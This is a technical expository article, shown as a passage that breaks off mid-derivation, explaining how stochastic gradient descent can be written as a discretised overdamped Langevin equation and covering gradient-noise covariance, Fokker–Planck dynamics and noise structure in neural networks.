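# Stochastic gradient descent as overdamped Langevin dynamics

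## Gradient descent, Brownian motion and the Langevin equation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model to data by changing the model's parameters in small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the slope of the error. The estimate is noisy because it uses only a few of the training examples. Most neural networks are trained with SGD or one of its variants. In physics, the overdamped Langevin equation describes a small particle that a force pushes downhill while the molecules of the surrounding fluid knock it about. In both cases a position changes by a downhill push plus a random kick, and with some care one can write the SGD update as a discretised Langevin equation. Physicists established long ago how such particles eventually behave. Whether a network in training behaves the same way is harder to establish, because it depends on how closely the noise in SGD resembles the noise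 in a fluid.

### Stochastic gradient descent

A model has parameters θ, a list of numbers that training adjusts. For each training example i, a loss function ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model predicts that example. In regression the usual loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the correct answer. The average over all N training examples is the risk:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

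This empirical risk is distinct from the expected risk, the average loss over the whole population that the examples came from. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, treats the two together because SGD works the same way on both, and only the source of the random examples differs. L means the empirical risk unless stated otherwise.

One can picture L as the height of a landscape over parameter space. Its gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of first derivatives, points in the direction of steepest ascent. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues λ are the curvatures of the landscape along perpendicular directions. The narrower a valley is, the larger the curvatures across it.

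Gradient descent moves against the gradient, with a step length η, the learning rate:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

For a single parameter θ with risk L = λθ²/2, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. θ therefore converges to the minimum if ηλ is between 0 and 2, and oscillates with growing amplitude if ηλ exceeds 2. For very small η, the steps closely follow the solution of dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with k steps corresponding to time t = kη.

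Each of these steps needs the gradients of all N examples. SGD makes do with a minibatch: at every step one draws B examples at random, averages their gradients to get an estimate ĝₖ of ∇L(θₖ), and sets

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηĝₖ

The computation per step now depends on B, not N. In one epoch, the time it takes to compute N example gradients, gradient descent makes one step and SGD makes N/B. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) explain the advantage in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient takes ten times as much computation as before and contains no new information, while an SGD step takes the same amount as before. Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, but large ones contain many examples that are nearly the same.

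If every example has the same chance of selection, the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. One can therefore rewrite SGD as gradient descent with an error:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηεₖ, where εₖ = ĝₖ − ∇L(θₖ)

The error εₖ is the gradient noise. Weissmann proves that its mean is zero whatever has happened up to step k, provided each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Averaging over B independent draws divides its variance by B. The noise need not be Gaussian, equally strong in all directions, or the same at different values of θ.

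Bottou and colleagues adapt a small example from Bertsekas that shows the effect of the noise. There is one parameter, θ, and the loss of each example is a parabola. The minima aᵢ of these parabolas are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so the risk has its minimum at 0. Suppose the parabolas all have the same shape, ℓᵢ = (θ − aᵢ)²/2, and SGD uses one example per step. At θ = −5, every example produces a step to the right, and SGD makes about as much progress per step as gradient descent with a fraction of the computation. At θ = 0.1, about 45% of the examples have their minimum further to the right and produce a step in the wrong direction. Bottou and colleagues call this neighbourhood of the minimum the "region of confusion". The gradient noise in this example is −aᵢ, whose variance is 1/3 for every θ, while the slope of the risk shrinks to zero as θ approaches the minimum.

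With a constant learning rate, θ does not come to rest. The older theory, which began with a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, uses learning rates that shrink over time. Weissmann gives the two classical conditions for convergence. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that θ can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. Learning rates proportional to 1/k satisfy both. The comparison with a particle in a fluid is most useful when the learning rate stays constant for a long time, because the jitter then persists and one can study its distribution.

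### A particle in a fluid

A pollen grain in water moves jerkily, because water molecules strike it from all sides and the blows do not quite cancel. Suppose that a force also acts on the grain, and that this force is the downhill slope of a potential energy U(x). Newton's second law for a grain of mass m, position X and velocity V is then

m dV = −∇U(X) dt − γV dt + √(2γT) dW, with dX = V dt

The first term on the right is the force. The second is friction, which opposes the velocity with coefficient γ. The third is the random blows, where T is the temperature in units of energy. The factor √(2γT) expresses the fluctuation–dissipation relation. The same molecular collisions both slow the grain and shake it, so the energy it loses to friction must balance the energy it gains from the blows at the temperature of the fluid.

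The symbol W denotes Brownian motion, also known as the Wiener process. Malham and Wiese (2010), in *An introduction to SDE simulation*, define it as a continuous random path with three properties. It starts at 0. Its change between times s and t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t − s. Its changes over intervals that do not overlap are independent. (In several dimensions each coordinate has its own independent Brownian motion.)

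Because the variance equals the elapsed time, the typical size of a change is the square root of that time. Over an interval of 0.01 the path typically moves by 0.1, ten times the length of the interval. Over an interval of 0.0001 it typically moves by 0.01, a hundred times the length. This ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so the path has no slope at any point and dW/dt does not exist as an ordinary function. Mathematicians therefore write a stochastic differential equation (SDE) with separate increments dt and dW and read it as shorthand for an integral.

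Now let friction dominate. Left to itself, the velocity of the grain decays over a time of about m/γ. In *Central limit theorem for the Smoluchowski–Kramers approximation* (2026) the argument turns on this separation of time scales: when the mass is small, the velocity settles much faster than the position changes, and the position alone follows a simpler equation. To find that equation, neglect the inertial term m dV:

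γ dX = −∇U(X) dt + √(2γT) dW

Divide by γ and measure time in units of γ. A Brownian increment grows only as the square root of the time unit, so γ drops out of both terms and what remains is the overdamped Langevin equation:

dX = −∇U(X) dt + √(2T) dW

Li and Wang (2022), in *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, state the same limit with β⁻¹ in place of T. Mass and friction have dropped out of the equation, leaving temperature as the only constant. The grain now behaves like a bead in honey, which moves only while something pushes it, because its velocity, rather than its acceleration, is proportional to the force. Plain gradient descent behaves the same way, since each step is proportional to the current slope. SGD with momentum carries over part of the previous step, so it is closer to the equation with inertia.

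Dropping the acceleration term needs a proof. For constant friction, the result goes back to Marian Smoluchowski and Hendrik Kramers. In *Overdamped limits for Langevin dynamics with position-dependent coefficients via L²-hypocoercivity*, Blassel (2026) bounds the error. Under smoothness conditions and for a suitable starting distribution, the expected distance between the full and the overdamped position over a fixed stretch of rescaled time falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the friction, so quadrupling the friction halves the bound. Blassel also treats friction that varies with position. In that case, simply dropping the term gives the wrong answer, because the correct limit contains an additional "noise-induced drift".

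### Simulating the equation

The Euler–Maruyama scheme is the simplest way to simulate an SDE. It divides time into steps of length Δt, holds the slope fixed during each step and adds a Gaussian kick with the variance that the Brownian motion would have accumulated:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − ∇U(Xₖ)Δt + √(2TΔt) ξₖ

Here ξₖ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn anew at each step. For example, suppose U = x²/2, T = 0.05 and Δt = 0.01, and the particle starts at x = 1. The slope there is 1, so the drift moves the particle by −0.01. The kick has a standard deviation of √0.001, or about 0.032. If the random number is 0.5, the particle ends the step at 1 − 0.01 + 0.016 = 1.006, slightly uphill of where it began.

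A single kick is thus typically three times as large as the drift in one step, but the drift has the larger effect over many steps because its contributions all have the same sign, while the kicks partly cancel. After 100 steps the drift has reduced the average position from 1 to about 0.37, and the kicks have produced a scatter of about 0.21 around that average. The drift scales as Δt and the kicks as √Δt. This difference matters a great deal for SGD, where η multiplies both the gradient and its noise.

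*Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) defines the SDE as the limit of the discrete scheme as the time step goes to zero. If the noise strength depends on position, one has to choose where in the step to evaluate it. The Itô convention uses the position at the start of the step, as the formula above does for the slope. If the noise strength is constant, the usual conventions all give the same limit.

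The effect of the noise depends on T. *Large Deviations in Stochastic Dynamics* (Cirigliano, Piñeros and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of small T. As T approaches zero, the random paths over a fixed time converge to the noiseless path, which for the Langevin equation is the smooth downhill curve that gradient descent follows with tiny steps. Ordinary fluctuations around that curve are Gaussian and proportional in size to √T. Excursions of a fixed size, such as a climb out of one valley into the next, remain possible but become exponentially rare.

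### From single paths to probability densities

The path of one particle is unpredictable, but the density p(x, t) of a large number of independent particles evolves by a deterministic law, the Fokker–Planck equation. Helias and colleagues derive it from the discrete scheme. In a short time h a particle at x moves by −U′(x)h on average, with a variance of 2Th. If one works out how the density changes under such moves and keeps only the terms proportional to h, the result in one dimension is

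∂p/∂t = ∂/∂x [U′(x)p] + T ∂²p/∂x²

In several dimensions the right-hand side becomes ∇·(p∇U) + T∇²p. Factors of 2 often cause mistakes here. Helias and colleagues write D for the variance of the noise per unit time, which is 2T, so their formulas have D/2 in place of T.

Since particles neither appear nor vanish, the density at a point can change only if more of them flow in than out. The Fokker–Planck equation expresses this when one writes it as ∂p/∂t = −∂J/∂x, with

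J = −U′(x)p − T ∂p/∂x

J is the probability current, the net flow of probability past x per unit time. Its first part is the drift down the potential, and its second is diffusion from crowded to sparse regions. Diffusion occurs because the kicks are equally likely in either direction, so more particles leave a crowded region than enter it from its sparser neighbours.

After a long time one expects the two parts to balance. Try the density p = exp(−U/T)/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability equal to 1. Its derivative is ∂p/∂x = −(U′/T)p, and therefore

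J = −U′p − T·(−U′/T)p = −U′p + U′p = 0

The current is zero at every x, so the density no longer changes. This density is the Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution. T is the rise in potential above the minimum that reduces the density to 1/e, or about 37%, of its value at the minimum. At 5T above the minimum, the density is below 1% of that value. The distribution exists only if exp(−U/T) has a finite integral. If the potential stays flat out to infinity along some direction, the integral is infinite and the particle wanders off along that direction forever.

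For U = x²/2 and T = 0.05, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−x²/0.1), which is a Gaussian with variance 0.05 and standard deviation of about 0.22. This process is called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and can be solved exactly. Its average position decays as exp(−t), so less than 1% of the starting displacement remains by t = 5. The simulation with Δt = 0.01 settles at a variance of 0.0503, and the small excess disappears as Δt goes to zero. For U = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, the variance is T/λ, so quadrupling the curvature halves the standard deviation.

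A state in which the current is zero everywhere satisfies detailed balance, which means that between any two neighbouring points, as much probability flows one way as the other. This is a stronger condition than a density that stays constant in time. In one dimension the two conditions are equivalent if the potential keeps the particle from escaping, because a steady current would have to enter at one end and leave at the other. In two or more dimensions the density can stay constant while probability circulates, as water in a stirred cup keeps its shape while it turns. The Gibbs distribution has no such circulation when the drift is −∇U and the noise has strength 2T in every direction and at every point.

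A physical particle doesn't need that uniform noise to have a Gibbs distribution. In the equation that Blassel derives, friction may vary with direction and position, and the Gibbs distribution still holds because the same matrix scales the force and sets the variance of the random kicks. This match comes from the fluctuation–dissipation relation, which Blassel has to assume for the proof. Nothing guarantees it in an algorithm such as SGD, where a person sets the learning rate and the noise comes from differences between training examples.

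## Writing the SGD update as a discretised Langevin equation

To connect SGD with the overdamped Langevin equation, we look for a version of that equation whose random increments, in an Euler–Maruyama simulation, have the same mean and covariance as the errors in SGD. Both means are zero, so the main task is to match the covariance.

### The covariance of the gradient noise

Let uᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ) be the difference between the gradient of example i and the full gradient. These differences add up to zero over the dataset, because ∇L is the average of the ∇ℓᵢ. The noise covariance is the average of their products:

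C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

C is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with one parameter, it is the variance of the example gradients.

The gradient of one randomly chosen example has mean ∇L and covariance C. A minibatch gradient is the average of B such gradients. If the draws are independent, the sum of the B gradients has covariance BC. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², so the minibatch gradient has covariance C/B.

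Independent draws can pick the same example twice. Standard training code fills a batch without repeats, which makes the noise slightly weaker, because an example that is already in the batch cannot take up another place. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let Iᵢ equal 1 if example i is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The variance of Iᵢ is B(N − B)/N², and the covariance of Iᵢ and Iⱼ for two different examples is −B(N − B)/(N²(N − 1)). The gradient noise is ε = (1/B) Σᵢ Iᵢuᵢ. Since the uᵢ sum to zero, the products uᵢuⱼᵀ over all pairs of different examples sum to −NC. Putting these together gives

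Cov(ε) = (1/B²) · [B(N − B)/N² + B(N − B)/(N²(N − 1))] · NC = (C/B) · (N − B)/(N − 1)

The factor (N − B)/(N − 1) is 1 for a batch of one example. It is 0 when the batch contains the whole dataset, in which case SGD turns into gradient descent. For N = 50,000 and B = 128 it is 0.997. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives the covariance for both ways of sampling and finds that they agree when N is much larger than the batch. The formulas below therefore use C/B. (Papers that define the covariance with 1/(N − 1) in place of 1/N have the factor 1 − B/N instead. The product is the same.)

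C usually changes with θ even though the sampling rule does not. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) writes the noise as the product of a matrix containing every example's gradient and a random weight vector that depends only on which examples are in the batch. The weights have the same distribution throughout training, but the gradients change with θ.

### Matching one step

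In the SGD update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηεₖ

the kick −ηεₖ has mean zero and covariance η²C/B. Now take a Langevin equation with the risk as its potential and a diffusion matrix D that is still unknown:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW

The square root of a matrix here means the symmetric matrix whose square is the original one. D takes the place of the temperature T in the simpler equation for the pollen grain, and allows the noise to differ between directions and between places. An Euler–Maruyama step of length Δt for this equation is

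θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ∇L(θₖ)Δt + √(2D(θₖ)Δt) ξₖ

The downhill moves agree if Δt = η. The kick now has covariance 2Dη, which must equal η²C/B. Hence

D(θ) = ηC(θ)/(2B)

and the Langevin equation for SGD is

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηC(θ)/B) dW

SGD computes its gradients at the start of each step, so the equation follows the Itô convention where C depends on θ. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, then C = σ²I and D = TI, where I is the identity matrix and T = ησ²/(2B). The equation is then the same as the one for the pollen grain.

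Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, derived the equation in this way for B = 1. They started from the discrete algorithm and looked for a differential equation to approximate it, the reverse of the usual practice in numerical analysis, and called the result a "stochastic modified equation". In a quadratic problem with many parameters, the equation predicted a total long-run variance of 1.813 at a learning rate of 0.005, and a run of SGD gave 1.928. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both figures were 0.0250.

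Stephan Mandt and colleagues independently derived a similar equation in 2015. In *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018), Li, Tai and E credit both works as the first to use SDEs to study the detailed behaviour of stochastic gradient algorithms, and describe both derivations as heuristic. Older stochastic approximation theory had already connected small fluctuations around the noiseless path with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, but its purpose was to estimate the algorithms' convergence rates.

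The correspondence gives a dictionary between training and physics:

| SGD | Particle in a fluid |
|---|---|
| Parameters θ | Position |
| Risk L(θ) | Potential energy |
| Negative gradient −∇L(θ) | Force |
| Learning rate η | Length of a time step (η also affects the strength of the noise) |
| Number of steps k | Time t = kη |
| Gradient noise times learning rate, −ηε | Net effect of molecular blows during one time step |
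| ηC(θ)/(2B) | Diffusion matrix D |
| ησ²/(2B), if C = σ²I | Temperature T |
| Momentum | Inertia, which the overdamped equation leaves out |

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a similar dictionary that also covers flat and sharp minima. They warn that the risk is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and can change during training. They also note that momentum multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), where m is the fraction of each step that carries over into the next.

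### Two examples with one parameter

Two small problems show how much depends on C. Both have two training examples and the same risk, L = θ²/2 up to an additive constant, so gradient descent behaves identically on them.

**Conflicting targets.** The two examples have losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², which are smallest at θ = 1 and θ = −1, as happens when two identical inputs have different labels. Their gradients, θ − 1 and θ + 1, average to θ and differ from it by −1 and +1, so the gradient variance C is 1 at every θ. The Langevin equation is dθ = −θ dt + √(η/B) dW, with temperature η/(2B).

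Suppose B = 1, η = 0.1 and θ starts at 1. If SGD draws the example with its target at 1, the gradient is 0 and θ stays at 1. If it draws the other, the gradient is 2 and θ moves to 0.8. These outcomes have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. The Euler–Maruyama step gives 0.9 + 0.1ξ, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

In the long run θ fluctuates around 0. The temperature is 0.05, so the Langevin equation gives a variance of 0.05. Each SGD step multiplies θ by 1 − η and adds or subtracts η, so a steady variance v satisfies v = (1 − η)²v + η². The exact variance for SGD is therefore v = η/(2 − η), or 0.0526 for η = 0.1.

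Li and colleagues used nearly the same example in their 2015 paper, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Omitting the factor ½ doubles every gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so the long-run variance of the Langevin equation is η instead of η/2. SGD at first approaches the minimum twice as fast as gradient descent for the same amount of computation, since a full gradient requires two example gradients. They calculated that this advantage ends after roughly (1/(4η)) ln(θ₀²/η) steps from a starting point θ₀, when the remaining distance is about as large as the fluctuations. With θ₀ = 1 and η = 0.005, this is about 265 steps.

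Suppose the two losses are ¼θ² and ¾θ², which share a minimum at θ = 0. Losses like these arise when a linear model without an intercept fits two data points on one line through the origin, so the same parameter value is best for both. The gradients are 0.5θ and 1.5θ, with average θ. They differ from this average by −0.5θ and +0.5θ, so their variance is C = 0.25θ². The Langevin equation is dθ = −θ dt + ½√(η/B) θ dW.

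With B = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies θ by either 0.95 or 0.85. From θ = 1, the mean after one step is again 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.05. The noise shrinks in proportion to θ and vanishes at θ = 0. If SGD draws each example 50 times in 100 steps, it reduces θ from 1 to about 0.000023, while gradient descent reduces it to about 0.000027. SGD with a constant learning rate therefore converges to θ = 0 here, whereas it keeps fluctuating when the targets conflict.

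The problem with the shared solution has no single temperature, because D = ηθ²/(8B) varies with θ. Large networks can resemble either example, depending on whether one setting of the parameters fits all the training data. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, study a related problem in many dimensions, where the noise transverse to certain sets of parameter values fades as θ approaches them. Under suitable conditions, the drift then outweighs the remaining noise and can trap θ near such a set.

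### What is exact and what is assumed

The minibatch gradient is exactly ∇L plus a noise term, at any learning rate and for any model. If the draws are independent, the noise has exactly zero mean and covariance C/B. Deriving the Langevin equation from this relies on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the kicks are Gaussian. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, justify this with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian. They sum over the examples in a batch, so the argument is weak for small batches. With conflicting targets and B = 1, for example, each kick is a coin flip. Another argument is to sum the kicks over many successive steps. If the learning rate is small, θ hardly moves during 100 steps, and the sum of 100 coin flips is already close to a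 Gaussian.

This second argument works for ordinary fluctuations but not for rare ones. With conflicting targets, B = 1 and η at most 1, SGD can never leave the interval from −1 to 1 once it is inside, because each step moves θ part of the way towards one of the targets. Under the Langevin equation with η = 0.1, θ is outside that interval about eight millionths of the time. This difference is negligible for an average, but it matters when calculating how often SGD crosses a high barrier.

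*Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (2019) studies how much the shape of the noise matters in practice by adding extra noise to SGD. The extra noise is the difference between the gradients of two further minibatches, scaled so that the total noise has the same covariance as in SGD with another learning rate and batch size, although its finer statistics remain very different. The paper concludes from its tests that the covariance almost entirely determines test performance.

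The second assumption is that the noise is independent between steps, and standard training violates it. Most programs shuffle the dataset once per epoch and then work through it batch by batch. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) points out that the earlier batches then determine the last one. If θ stayed fixed for an epoch of M batches, the batch gradients would average exactly to ∇L and the M noise terms would sum to zero, so the noise terms must be negatively correlated. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calculates the correlation between any two of them as −1/(M − 1).

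For an epoch of 1,000 steps, this correlation is only about −0.001, but its effect adds up over the epoch. If θ stayed fixed, the shuffled noise terms would cancel, whereas 1,000 independent terms would add up to a sum about 32 times as large as a typical single term. In real training θ moves during the epoch, so the cancellation is incomplete. The cancellation matters most in flat directions. Where the curvature is λ, the effect of a noise term fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. If that is longer than an epoch, most of the effect remains when the later terms that offset it are added.

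*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) measures the effect of shuffling on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It compares many runs with the same initial parameters, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, which differ only in whether examples can recur within an epoch. Shuffling considerably reduces the spread between runs. It can also change the average path. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* expands one epoch in powers of the learning rate and finds terms that average to those of gradient descent when the draws are independent but leave a bias when the data are shuffled. For shuffled training, D = ηC/(2B) therefore describes the noise of each step correctly but not how the noise accumulates.

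The third assumption is that continuous time can replace discrete steps. Mandt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the learning rate or the gradients are small. With conflicting targets at η = 0.1, the Langevin equation underestimates the variance of SGD by 5%. At η = 1, it gives a variance of 0.5, but the variance of SGD is 1, because each step with B = 1 lands exactly on the target of the example just drawn and θ jumps between −1 and 1. Li and others later proved bounds on this kind of error for small learning rates.

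Mandt and colleagues also assume that C is constant and that the risk is quadratic. They need both assumptions to turn the Langevin equation into an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which they can solve. They justify the assumptions for SGD that stays close to one minimum, but the general correspondence requires neither. The example with conflicting targets satisfies both, while the example with a shared solution has a quadratic risk but a C that varies even very near the minimum.

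### The two roles of the learning rate

When one simulates a given Langevin equation, the time step is a matter of numerical accuracy. Making it 100 times smaller makes each kick 10 times smaller, because kicks scale as √Δt, and the total effect of the noise over one unit of time stays the same. Making the learning rate of SGD 100 times smaller makes each kick 100 times smaller. One unit of time now contains 1/η steps, each with a kick of covariance η²C/B, so the kicks accumulate a covariance of

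(1/η) · η²C/B = ηC/B

The learning rate is both the time step and part of the noise strength. In a 2015 example by Li and colleagues, doubling the learning rate doubles both the initial speed per step and the long-run variance.

If η goes to zero while B stays fixed, the noise disappears and SGD converges to gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), rather than to the Langevin equation. Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat the Langevin equation as a family of equations, one for each learning rate, whose diffusion term vanishes in this limit. To study SGD at η = 0.1, one uses the equation for η = 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore insist on keeping √η in the noise term, since without it the fluctuations would not shrink with the learning rate as they do in SGD.

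One can obtain a true limit by separating the two roles, as Lanconelli and Lauria (2022), in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic gradient descent*, do. They consider the altered scheme

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h∇L(θₖ) − √(hη) εₖ

where h is the time step and η only sets the noise strength. For h = η this is SGD. If h goes to zero while η stays fixed, the random path converges in distribution to the solution of the Langevin equation, provided that the example gradients and the covariance vary smoothly enough. They do not have to assume Gaussian kicks, because the number of kicks per unit of time grows without limit and their sum becomes Gaussian.

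With conflicting targets, B = 1, η = 0.1 and h = 0.001, the altered scheme makes 100 coin flips of size 0.01 in the time SGD makes one flip of size 0.1. Both produce a variance of 0.01 over that time. The theorem explains why Gaussian noise is the natural choice for the equation, but it concerns the altered scheme, not the SGD used to train a network at η = 0.1.

In principle, one could also keep the noise strength D constant by reducing B in proportion to η, until B reaches 1. Increasing η and B in proportion also leaves D unchanged, which is the idea behind the linear scaling rule for large batches.

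### Which risk is the potential

The potential is the average loss over the dataset or population from which the minibatches are drawn, and C must be the covariance over the same source. Li and colleagues (2018) cover both cases by defining the objective as an expected loss over a random index, which may stand for one of N stored examples or for a new draw from a population.

The potential is the training risk if training goes through a finite dataset many times, and the population risk if every example is fresh. For example, suppose that targets in the population are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that a dataset of 100 examples contains 55 targets of 1 and 45 of −1. With the same squared loss as before, the training risk is lowest at 0.1 and the population risk at 0. SGD that resamples the dataset fluctuates around 0.1, however long it runs, while SGD on fresh examples fluctuates around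 0. C is almost the same in both cases, 0.99 for the dataset and 1 for fresh examples.

During the first epoch on a finite dataset, either the population risk or the training risk can serve as the potential. Each batch is a fresh sample from the population, so the noise relative to the population risk is independent from step to step. The noise relative to the training risk is anti-correlated because the batches are drawn without replacement. The population risk is the more convenient potential for a single pass through a large dataset. From the second epoch on, the examples are no longer fresh, and the training risk is the potential to use.

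The choice matters when the data contain errors. Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, train networks on datasets in which some labels are wrong. A wrong label that stays in the dataset contributes to the drift as well as to the random kicks, even though it is called "label noise". If a fraction τ of the labels is wrong, the training gradient is (1 − τ) times the average gradient of the correctly labelled examples plus τ times that of the wrongly labelled ones, so the wrong labels shift the minimum of the potential in which the particle moves. Bae and colleagues find that the part due to wrong labels increasingly dominates as training goes on, and pulls the network towards memorising the errors.

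Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, use an expected loss as the potential. They study data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training data, such as rotated images. Their minibatches are independent draws from a distribution that the transformations leave unchanged, and they compute both the expected loss and the noise covariance over that distribution.

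### Converting formulas from the literature

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different quantities. Whatever the notation, dividing the covariance of the random part of a single SGD step by 2η gives D, because the random increment in an Euler–Maruyama step of length η has covariance 2Dη.

Most disagreements concern the batch size. Some papers write Σ for the covariance of a single example's gradient, and others for that of the minibatch gradient, which already includes the factor 1/B. The factor of 2 also causes confusion. The lecture slides *Stationary Distributions of SDEs and Temperature* (McAllester, 2020) derive a diffusion flow of −½ησ² dp/dx, where p is the probability density and ησ² is the variance of the random kicks per unit time. The long-run density is then proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)), so the temperature in the notation used here is ησ²/2, although the slides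 loosely call η the temperature.

| Source | Noise as written there | What the covariance refers to | D in that notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 and 2018 | √η σ dW, with σσᵀ = Σ | Single example, with B = 1 | ηΣ/2 |
| Bae and colleagues | Kick ξ√η, where ξ has covariance 2D | Single example | ηΣ/(2B) |
| Huang and Deng | √(η/S) C^(1/2) dW, with batch size S | Single example | ηC/(2S) |
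| Mandt and colleagues | (ϵ/√S) B dW, with learning rate ϵ, batch size S and BBᵀ = C | Single example | ϵC/(2S), after rescaling time |
| Ramachandran and Sra | √(ηΣ) dW | Minibatch | ηΣ/2 |
| Ankirchner and Perko | √(hΣ) dW, with learning rate h | Gradient used in one step | hΣ/2 |
| McAllester | Kick ε√Δt, where ε has covariance ηΣ | Gradient used in one step | ηΣ/2 |

Papers differ in what they call D or the "diffusion matrix". *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) uses D for the covariance of a single example's gradient and includes the batch size in the temperature, so its D corresponds to C here. (Its formula for batches without repeats also has a sign error. The coefficient of the squared mean gradient should be 1 + 1/(N − 1), not 1 − 1/(N − 1).) Li and colleagues (2018) call σ, the square root of the covariance, the "diffusion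 matrix".

Mandt and colleagues count one SGD step as one unit of time instead of η. This multiplies both the drift and the diffusion matrix by η, making them −η∇L and ηD. The process therefore runs η times as fast per unit of time, but its long-run distribution is the same because it depends only on the balance between drift and diffusion.

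## What gradient noise looks like in neural networks

In the diffusion matrix D = ηC/(2B), the practitioner chooses the learning rate η and the batch size B, but the noise covariance C depends on the network, the data and the current parameters. In the pollen grain's equation, the kicks are Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point. In neural networks, their strength varies enormously with direction and considerably with position, and researchers still disagree about whether the gradient noise is Gaussian.

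For a network with a million parameters, the gradient noise covariance matrix C has a trillion entries. Most studies therefore use small networks or measure only a few properties of C, such as its trace (the total variance over all directions) or the variance along a few chosen directions.

### Noise in a small fraction of directions

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto computed the eigenvalues of C for several small image classifiers. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the noise along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank of C is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank was 1.8% of the number of parameters for a convolutional network and 0.6% for a fully connected one. It was 0.34% on CIFAR-10 and 0.47% on CIFAR-100, which contain small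 photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

Numerical eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so these percentages depend on a cutoff. Chaudhari and Soatto ignored every eigenvalue smaller than the product of the largest eigenvalue, the number of parameters and the machine precision. With 100,000 parameters and single-precision arithmetic, that cutoff would be about 1% of the largest eigenvalue, so the ignored directions may still have some noise, but much less than the strongest ones.

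Gradient noise is concentrated in few directions partly because networks often have far more parameters than training examples. The noise covariance C is an average of N rank-one matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the gradient on example i minus the mean gradient. The uᵢ sum to zero, so C has rank at most N − 1. For a network with 5 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, that is less than 1% of the number of parameters. Similar examples also have similar gradients, which further reduces the number of directions with substantial noise.

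The strength of the noise depends on how varied the data is. Chaudhari and Soatto report a mean eigenvalue of 0.27 for CIFAR-10, 0.43 for CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and 0.98 for CIFAR-100. Two networks with the same learning rate and batch size can therefore have quite different noise.

If a particle received kicks in only 1% of its directions, it would slide downhill in the others, except where the slope couples them to the noisy ones. The average of the eigenvalues of D can still be called a temperature, but hardly any single direction has that temperature. In their analysis of SGD's long-run distribution, Chaudhari and Soatto also derive from the unequal noise that SGD tends to move in closed loops.

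### Why the noise resembles the Hessian

Gradient noise is generally strongest in the directions where the risk has the largest curvature. The usual explanation, which applies to classifiers, uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to its parameters.

Suppose the network assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each possible label y of an input x, and the loss of an example is the negative log-likelihood ℓ = −log p(y | x, θ), also known as the cross-entropy loss. Differentiating it twice gives

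∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − (∇²p)/p

Now average over the labels, giving each label the probability that the network assigns to it. The last term becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the second derivative of a constant vanishes. Hence

average of ∇²ℓ = average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ

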